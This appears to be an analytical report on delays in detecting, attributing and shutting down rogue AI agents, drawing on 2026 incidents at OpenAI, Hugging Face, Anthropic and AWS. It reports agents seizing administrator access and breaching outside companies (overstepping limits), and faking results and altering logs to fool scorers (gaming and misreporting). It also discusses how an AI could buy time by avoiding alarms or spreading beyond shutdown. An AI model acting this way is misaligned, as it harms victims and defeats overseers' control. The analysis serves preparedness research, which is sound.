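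OpenAI found the last copy it has reported ten days after the alert and nine days after the attack was attributed to its agents. The company owned or controlled the computers, knew which model it was looking for and met no known resistance at this stage. Most of the risk had presumably gone by July 20, when OpenAI blocked the test completely and cut the research systems' outside connections, but a hostile system would need only one forgotten copy to keep running.

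As a broader precaution, OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused, for two weeks, the training that prepares its newest models for release. The largest training run it was planning stayed on hold until August 28. OpenAI was using the time to strengthen its safeguards. It had already identified and stopped the models behind the attack, so uncertainty about who was responsible did not delay the pause.

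### Delays in other AI incidents

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organizations during tests that dated back to April. Anthropic therefore took at most three to four months to recognize the earliest breach, and it may have recognized it before the announcement.

An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, led to a different dispute. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that an AWS system had been down for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change it. According to the newspaper's sources, the agent had decided to delete the environment it was working on and rebuild it. Amazon replied that the cause was human error in setting access permissions, and that the same thing could have happened with any other tool. It added that the outage affected only one service,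 which customers use to track their spending, in one region.

Both accounts can be true, since an agent may have made the damaging change and a person may have given it too much power. Amazon's engineers could presumably see from their own records which tool had made the change, so the two-month delay before the story came out is better evidence of how willing Amazon was to publish than of how hard the cause was to find.

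| Incident | When it happened | When a company recognized it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS outage | Mid-December 2025 | Presumably during the outage | February 2026 |
| Three breaches by Anthropic's models | From April 2026 | By July 30 | July 30 |
| Agents take control of an OpenAI server | June 26, 2026 | First alert June 27; administrator access found July 5 | By August 5 |
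| Attack on Hugging Face | July 11–13, 2026 | Hugging Face, about July 13; OpenAI's role, July 20 | Attack, July 16; OpenAI's role, July 21 |

In the two OpenAI cases, the company took about nine days after the first serious act to understand what its agents had done. The delays came from weak monitoring, a mistaken decision to let a test continue, and two companies not knowing that they had the same problem. These companies lost more than a week even without a flood of public rumor, which would have been another obstacle.

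Identifying the agents also did not settle who should be held responsible for them. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew the source, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under US computer-crime law.

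### How a system in hiding would differ

The agents in these tests were easy to trace once somebody looked in the right place. They stored material for attacks on two companies in the same outside account, put stolen files in public repositories and wrote down their plans. An AI trying to stay hidden would presumably avoid this, so tracing it could take longer than nine days.

The agents did conceal some of their activity. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their sample showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked results. In one transcript, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and in the cases the researchers saw, they never mentioned fooling people. But false records can also mislead human investigators.

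OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its scoring and monitoring systems ultimately receive. This seems to conflict with the researchers' finding that agents had altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, though OpenAI and the researchers may be describing different logs. The faked results the researchers found were small and obvious, and they acknowledge they could have missed more convincing ones. Hugging Face also had to separate real damage from what it called "decoy activity", but it has not explained what the decoys were or how much time they took.

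An AI may be harder to catch during a test than in ordinary use. OpenAI was running these models without the safeguards it puts on the versions customers use, and it says those safeguards would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. It also expected agents in this test to attack software, so an alarm about an attack was less surprising than it would have been from a customer-service program. Staff might stop a commercial product sooner for the same behavior, although stopping it would interrupt paying customers.

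Where the AI is running matters more. OpenAI could stop these agents because they depended on its computers. OpenAI's report describes stolen credentials, data and source code, but no copy of the model running elsewhere. If an AI had already copied itself to machines outside its developer's control, investigators would have to find those machines too.

False reports might have delayed the two companies in connecting the attack to OpenAI's agents. If a criminal group had claimed responsibility on July 16, Hugging Face might have spent days checking the claim, since it was already thinking of a human attacker using an AI. OpenAI would have had even less reason to look at its own tests. But the July 19 alert came from equipment inside OpenAI, and the stolen credentials would have matched whatever anyone claimed online, so a false claim would probably have caused little delay after that. It could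 have caused more if the agents had stopped attacking OpenAI after July 13 and the alert had never come.

The known incidents are also an incomplete sample. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies and wants developers to log them systematically. Even a complete log would contain only incidents that somebody had noticed. If an AI has acted against outsiders and nobody has traced the action to it, the delay is still growing and is not included in any average.

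## What hours or days of delay are worth in repair, relief and shutdown

Engineers restored power in Ukraine and Spain long before anyone fully explained the failures, but OpenAI's agents kept working until somebody noticed what they were doing. The table compares the cases, with times counted from the start of each failure. The last column includes only delays supported by evidence.

| Case | Detection | Diagnosis | Attribution | Action | Delay from noise |
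|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 | About 40 minutes for the first failures | 3 months | No attacker | No early load shedding; US power back within 4 days | None shown |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Immediate | Roughly, the same day; in detail, months | Days (Ukraine); 5½ years (United States) | Power back within about 6 hours | None measured; a few hours at most |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Seconds | 50 days | No attacker; liability disputed | Outside power in 11 minutes; Spain restored in 18½ hours | None shown |
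| US ground stop, 2026 | Minutes | Source in about 4 hours; cause disputed after 19 days | No attacker | Departures stopped in 18 to 24 minutes | None shown |
| Hurricane Helene, 2024 | Not measured for cut-off towns | Not needed | Not needed | Varied by town | About 2 days for home visits, partly because of a real threat |
| UNFI, 2025 | Same day | Same day | Not public | Orders by hand from the next day | None shown |
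| China, 1959–61 | Villagers at once; leaders much later | No agreed date | Leaders blamed local officials | About 8 months | Part of the 8 months; share unknown |
| Somalia, 2010–11 | Drought warning, August 2010 | Drought, known from the start | Not needed | Little aid for most of 11 months | Little or none |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | About 2 days | An AI, by day 5 | 9 days | Intruders locked out after about 2 days; OpenAI's tests stopped after 8 | None shown |

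The dates of the Hugging Face attack are slightly uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, but Hugging Face's own statements suggest that it did both on about the same day. In either case, Hugging Face locked the intruders out about a week before it knew whose they were.

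False information probably cost the most time in North Carolina and China, where relief workers and officials depended on what other people told them.

### A formula for added delay

Responders often have to wait for equipment and people as well as for information. Let R be the time when they get the recognition they need, and P the time when they finish the preparation they can do without it. Both times run from the start of the failure. Work begins at whichever comes later:

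start = max(R, P)

If noise holds up recognition by d hours, work begins at max(R + d, P), so the added delay is

max(R + d, P) − max(R, P)

When preparation takes P hours and recognition takes a shorter R hours, responders have P − R hours to spare, and noise delays them only if it lasts longer than that. When recognition finishes last, d hours of noise delay them by the full d hours.

R depends on the kind of recognition the work requires. The numbers in these three examples are invented, and all times are in hours.

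| Example | Recognition needed | R | P | d | Start without noise | Start with noise | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid restart | Detection and a rough diagnosis | 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Aid to a cut-off town | Detection of what the town lacks | 10 | 16 | 12 | 16 | 22 | 6 |
| Shutdown of the AI | Attribution | 72 | 1 | 48 | 72 | 120 | 48 |

In the grid example, operators are unsure for three extra hours how far the outage extends, but this doesn't delay the restart because they find out half an hour before the first power station and the crews are ready. They could also argue for months about who caused the blackout without delaying the restart. But if they feared that an intruder could still open the breakers, they might wait for investigators, which would make the case more like the shutdown example.

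In the relief example, a message that the town has run out of insulin would normally reach the relief agency after ten hours. Dozens of invented requests from other places delay it until hour 22. The helicopter has been ready since hour 16, so the town loses six hours. If the crew flew to one of the invented emergencies instead of waiting, as it might, the town would also lose the time that trip took.

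The developer in the shutdown example can stop its AI within an hour, but does not learn until hour 72 that its AI is responsible. Noise pushes that discovery back to hour 120, which delays the shutdown by the full 48 hours. Cutting the developer's preparation from an hour to a minute would not remove this delay, because the developer still would not start until hour 120.

The formula leaves out some ways noise can do harm. Noise can also slow preparation if the people who load trucks or plan routes have to check false reports, as they did at the short-staffed relief center in North Carolina. If checking takes the grid crews two hours, P rises from 4 to 6 and the restart comes two hours late, even though recognition still comes early enough. The formula also misses interruptions such as FEMA's pause in home visits, because it covers only the wait before work begins.

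### What the AI gains from each delay

A longer blackout can kill people, as the estimated 90 excess deaths in New York in 2003 suggest. But the AI gains from a delayed repair only if the delay hinders the people who could stop it, mainly the developer's security staff, the companies that run the computers, and the officials who can give them orders. A blackout in another region would barely affect these people, but one in their own city might hinder them, because they would have trouble reaching each other by phone and some would go home to look after their families.

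A national outage lasting several days could plausibly also take up most of a government's attention, but none of the cases here shows an outage keeping investigators from tracing an attacker.

Late relief helps the AI even less. The residents of a cut-off mountain town suffer, but they have no part in controlling an AI. If a government kept failing to help people for months, they might lose confidence in it, and later emergency orders could be harder to enforce, but six lost hours are unlikely to have that effect.

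A late shutdown helps the AI directly by letting it keep working. The AI might gain even more if investigators misidentified the cause. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND in which participants played senior US security officials. In the scenario, a cyberattack had disrupted water and power systems across the country and killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems around the world.

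The players favored an assertive response if China had attacked, one that would also deter it from moving against Taiwan, but they wanted China's help in locking down networks if the culprit was a rogue AI. They thought it would be very difficult to do both. Convincing false evidence against China could therefore lead them to alienate their most important partner, and they might not be able to repair the relationship as soon as they learned the truth. The formula leaves out this loss because it assumes that people with the wrong answer only wait.

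The exercises show what people would ask for in such a crisis, but not how long attribution would take, because the week was part of the script. Each exercise lasted two hours. Current or former US officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts filled the rest.

### What AI agents can do in hours or days

The attack on Hugging Face is the best current evidence of how an AI might use extra time. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or about 163 an hour. At that rate, an AI could take about 7,800 more actions in the 48 hours of the shutdown example.

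Counting actions exaggerates what the agents achieved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many of them had found the right answer to their exercise days earlier and kept going because they misunderstood how the test was scored. Their work on Hugging Face did not improve their scores. One group's constant updates also blocked another group's work, and requests to pause did not help.

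The access they gained is a better measure. The table uses OpenAI's dates.

| Date in July 2026 | What the agents had gained |
|---|---|
| 8 | Contact with each other and with the internet, after OpenAI's repairs had cut both |
| 10 | 14 working Hugging Face credentials |
| 11 | The ability to run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 | Administrator-level access to several groups of those servers |
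| 13 | Forged administrator credentials for a server inside OpenAI |
| 19 | Administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research servers |

Between July 10 and July 12, the agents went from holding a few passwords to controlling large parts of another company's systems, so those two extra days were worth a great deal. The agents made another large gain in the six days after July 13, though OpenAI gives less detail about how quickly it came.

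After the July repairs, the agents took five days to get from their first messages to administrator credentials. Earlier, they had taken 45 days. OpenAI dates their first message to each other to May 12 and their first administrator access to June 26. The ninefold difference doesn't measure how much faster the agents had become, because the early messages came from training runs, while the July agents were putting an unusually large effort into a very hard test.

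Routine repairs also set the agents back. OpenAI's work on its server in early July wiped out their message board as a side effect, and Hugging Face canceled their access on July 13 without knowing whose agents they were. So ordinary security work can take away some of what an AI has gained, even when nobody is ready to shut it down.

### A level, growing or irreversible position

How much an AI gains from two more days depends on how the computers, credentials and money it controls change in that time. If they stay the same, each extra hour is worth about as much as the last. For example, an AI with access to one set of servers that steals ten files an hour would get 480 more files from a 48-hour delay. This may be serious, but the developer can still stop the AI with the same command as before.

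If an AI's position grows during the delay, later hours are worth more. An AI whose access doubles every 12 hours would have 16 times as much after 48 hours. If its access doubled every ten days, it would have about 15% more after the same 48 hours. Both rates are invented. The Hugging Face agents grew quickly for a few days and then lost much of what they had, so their record doesn't support a steady rate of doubling.

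*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a related idea, the gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to control them. The gap widens whenever the AI's capability grows faster than that capacity. But neither capability nor capacity for control has an agreed unit of measurement, and a wider gap does not necessarily mean that control has failed. People may have started with plenty of margin, or they may have had too little even while the gap stayed constant. The paper also warns that severe disruption is much weaker evidence than a permanent loss of control. A blackout, however long, does not show that an AI's position has become irreversible.

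Delaying shutdown could have irreversible consequences if the AI spreads in the meantime. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider an AI technically relatively easy to shut down while it is confined to data centers, but they are not sure that anyone could shut it down once it has spread widely across personal computers. Gruetzemacher similarly describes a short window in which a capable system has begun to operate independently but still depends on computers that people can identify.

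Suppose that in each hour there is a small chance, h, that the AI passes this point. The probability that noise makes the difference is the probability that it passes the point after R but before R + d:

e^(−hR) − e^(−h(R + d))

The next table uses the invented times from the shutdown example, with R at 72 hours and d at 48.

| Chance per hour (h) | Irreversible before shutdown, without noise | With noise | Difference |
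|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.5 points |
| 1% | 51% | 70% | 19 points |
| 10% | 99.9% | Almost 100% | Less than 0.1 points |

Noise makes little difference when the AI is very slow, because the developer will almost certainly stop it in time anyway, or when it is very fast, because it has usually passed the point before investigators would have identified it even without noise. The difference is largest, at about 19 points, when the AI needs about 94 hours on average, which is between the two shutdown times.

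Nobody has measured h for any real system. OpenAI has not reported any copy of its model running outside its control, so the July attack can't be used to estimate how long that would take. People disagree about whether hours of confusion could be decisive or hardly matter, perhaps mainly because they assume different values of h.

### The AI's own need for power and data centers

An AI that blacks out a region may shut down the computers it runs on. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would need to operate worldwide: data centers, networks, robots, factories and electricity. Losing any of these would limit the AI, although it could survive in one place with only some of them.

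*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrower dependence. Today's most capable agents have to send each step of their reasoning through one of a few cloud companies, so an AI that disrupted those companies, or the networks that lead to them, would harm itself.

This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would benefit from a long blackout across a whole continent, but it is less convincing for a shorter or more distant one. Large data centers usually have generators and fuel for at least a day. Cloud companies also have sites in many regions, so an AI running in Oregon could lose nothing from a blackout in Spain.

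A food shortage would affect the AI's computers only through the people who maintain them, deliver their fuel and replace broken parts. Those people could keep working through a few days of empty shelves, but not through months of hunger. Unless robots can do all that work, a lasting collapse of the food supply would damage the AI as well as its opponents. A short disruption would be less risky for the AI, but would also do less to weaken its opponents.

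### Alarms and clues

A visible disruption may also be a poor way for an AI to gain working time, and causing no blackout at all could work better. In early July, OpenAI's staff discovered that agents had administrator access only after the agents overloaded a server and caused an outage. If the agents had put less load on the server, they might have kept that access longer.

Alarm also makes people more willing to take drastic steps. Players in the RAND exercises said uncertainty about further attacks would push them toward more aggressive responses, even disruptive ones. If the AI's fabricated reports made an outage look larger than it was, officials might cut off more computers sooner.

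But people can be alarmed about the wrong thing. OpenAI responded to the July outage by repairing the server and restarting its tests. After a blackout, investigators would start by looking at the grid company and foreign hackers, and the developer's staff might not look into it for days. The alarm helps most if it leads somebody to check AI systems early.

The false reports could link the failure to an AI, because writing thousands of posts takes a lot of computing and the company providing it keeps records of use and payment. Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 specialists in security and AI, list 12 traces that might reveal an AI outside human control. Of the traces linked to infrastructure, they consider traffic to cloud companies the most reliable. They also recommend looking for an AI that does far more than its task requires, or uses very advanced skills for a trivial purpose.

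Posting nonstop, faster than any human could, is one of the 12 signs, but it is rated as weak evidence because it is easy to imitate. Ordinary spammers already post around the clock. People in China used AI to make false flood videos for attention, so proof that an AI wrote a post doesn't show whether the AI was acting on its own.

Bollinger and colleagues also conclude that no one can detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence from public information alone. Cloud companies hold the most useful records, but the people looking for dangerous AI behavior mostly work elsewhere. The attack on Hugging Face, three weeks after they published, fits this assessment. An outside company had copied some of the agents' files, but no one traced the attack to OpenAI from them.

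Noise can therefore shorten R as well as lengthen it. A few convincing false reports would leave fewer traces than a very large number, but would also cause less confusion. No one has measured which effect is larger.

### Stopping a system on suspicion

People can also act before attribution, as the FAA did when it stopped departures without knowing what was wrong with its network. Suppose there is a probability p that a particular AI is responsible. Stopping it by mistake costs C, and leaving it running when it is responsible costs L. Stopping it is the cheaper choice on average when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, or

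p > C / (C + L)

Suppose L is $99 million. If the AI is running only in an internal test, and stopping it by mistake would cost $1 million, the developer should stop it once p exceeds 1%. If the AI is a popular commercial service and a mistaken stop would cost $50 million, p has to exceed 34%. These numbers are invented too, but the comparison helps explain why OpenAI, which lost little by stopping its tests on July 19, could do so without knowing about the link to Hugging Face.

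Noise is unlikely to change a decision with such a low threshold. A false claim by a hacker group might lower the developer's estimate from 30% to 10%, which is still well above 1%. The same claim could change the decision about the commercial service if investigators' estimate had been close to 34%.

Precautions that cover a whole country can also disrupt many people. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) reports that the disruption in November affected more than 1.5 million passengers. The FAA knew which flights to stop, but a government that suspected "an AI" would have to choose which of many companies' models to shut down. Hospitals and power companies might be using some of those models to cope with the emergency.

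The RAND players listed steps worth taking whoever was responsible, including isolating data centers that an attacker might have compromised and strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure. But they thought the US government had little ability to carry out a selective shutdown, and did not know which systems were most at risk. They wanted plans, contacts with companies and a secure means of communication in place before the crisis.

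### Response plans

Most proposed plans try to bring either R or P forward. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) argues that the US government should get better at detecting and preparing for urgent threats from AI, including loss of control. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes building on China's existing emergency system, which has had a standard structure for plans and institutions since the early 2000s. An existing chain of command could reduce P considerably, because officials would not have to decide during the emergency who is in charge.

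RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a five-level warning scale. At level 2, worrying behavior appears in isolated incidents. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, deliberate concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work and few containment options remain.

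Much of that scale depends on counting incidents across many uses of AI, which suits a problem that builds up over months. In a fast attack, officials might need to respond to the tenth incident before they had confirmed the second. The count could also be too high because of false reports of AI misbehavior, or too low because genuine reports were doubted.

Gruetzemacher sorts containment into three classes by the damage it would do.

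| Class | What responders might stop | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Particular systems, up to a single data center | Limited |
| 1 | Several data centers, parts of the network, robots | Serious disruption |
| 2 | Power and production over a wide area | Catastrophic, possibly for billions of people |

Officials need stronger evidence for higher classes. No government would cut off a continent's electricity on a suspicion that would be enough for a developer to stop a single test. For class 2, Gruetzemacher wants very high confidence and approval at the highest political level, but he concedes that officials may be unable to reach that confidence quickly. Noise could therefore cause the longest delay in the most dangerous incidents.

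He suggests agreeing in advance what the people running infrastructure should do if they cannot reach anyone with authority. He also recommends strengthening food, medicine and power supplies, because officials who know people can cope with a shutdown will be more willing to order one. The same supplies would reduce the harm from an outage caused by an AI.

Companies are working on smaller measures. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that lets an operator stop one request, one agent or a whole company account. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced AI chips should run only with a valid license. Both would shorten P, but neither would save time in the shutdown example, because the developer is waiting for attribution.

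Monitoring could help more, because it shortens R. Anthropic tested its monitors ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. Axios reports that they caught eight attacks every time, 12 in some trials and 20 in none. The attacks were designed to be difficult, so the results don't show what share of real misbehavior the monitors would catch. But a developer cannot assume that its monitors will alert it before a grid company calls.

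OpenAI's new rule requires staff to pause anything they cannot clear within 30 minutes. They can therefore stop a system without first establishing what caused the failure, and they need a good reason to let it continue. If the alarm comes at hour 6 in the shutdown example, the developer stops the AI by about hour 7, and the 48 hours of confusion outside the company give it no extra time. Too many false alarms could weaken the rule, because staff who have paused harmless work every day for a month will be tempted to explain away the next alert.

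### Reporting deadlines

Laws in the European Union, California and New York require AI developers to report some incidents to the authorities. The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models.

| Rule | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
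| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A death | 10 days |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
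| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours |

These periods start when the developer becomes aware of the incident, not when the harm begins. Under the EU code, the two days run from when the company learns that its model was involved, so noise that delays attribution also delays the report. In the shutdown example, the developer attributes the failure to its AI at hour 120. Its report would be due on day 7 under the EU code, day 8 in New York and day 20 in California (day 6 if lives were at immediate risk). Without noise, each report would be due two days earlier. In every case, the developer should already have stopped the AI by the deadline.

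Some incidents may not meet the legal definitions. A blackout that ends within a day is serious but perhaps not "irreversible", so the two-day EU deadline might not apply. California's definition mostly covers incidents that kill or injure people, and deceptive behavior by a model that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

Early reports could still help people connect two incidents. OpenAI found on July 5 that its agents had administrator access to an internal server. If a 72-hour rule had covered that discovery, the report would have been due on July 8, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. With a 15-day deadline, it would have been due on July 20, the day the two companies worked out the connection themselves.

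Someone would also have to compare the developer's report with the victim's. Power companies generally report outages to energy regulators, and hacked companies generally report attacks to the police or a cybersecurity agency, but under the AI laws developers report to other offices. Hugging Face had told law enforcement about its attack by July 16. An official who had both that report and one from OpenAI about agents breaking out of a test could have asked OpenAI to check its logs that day.
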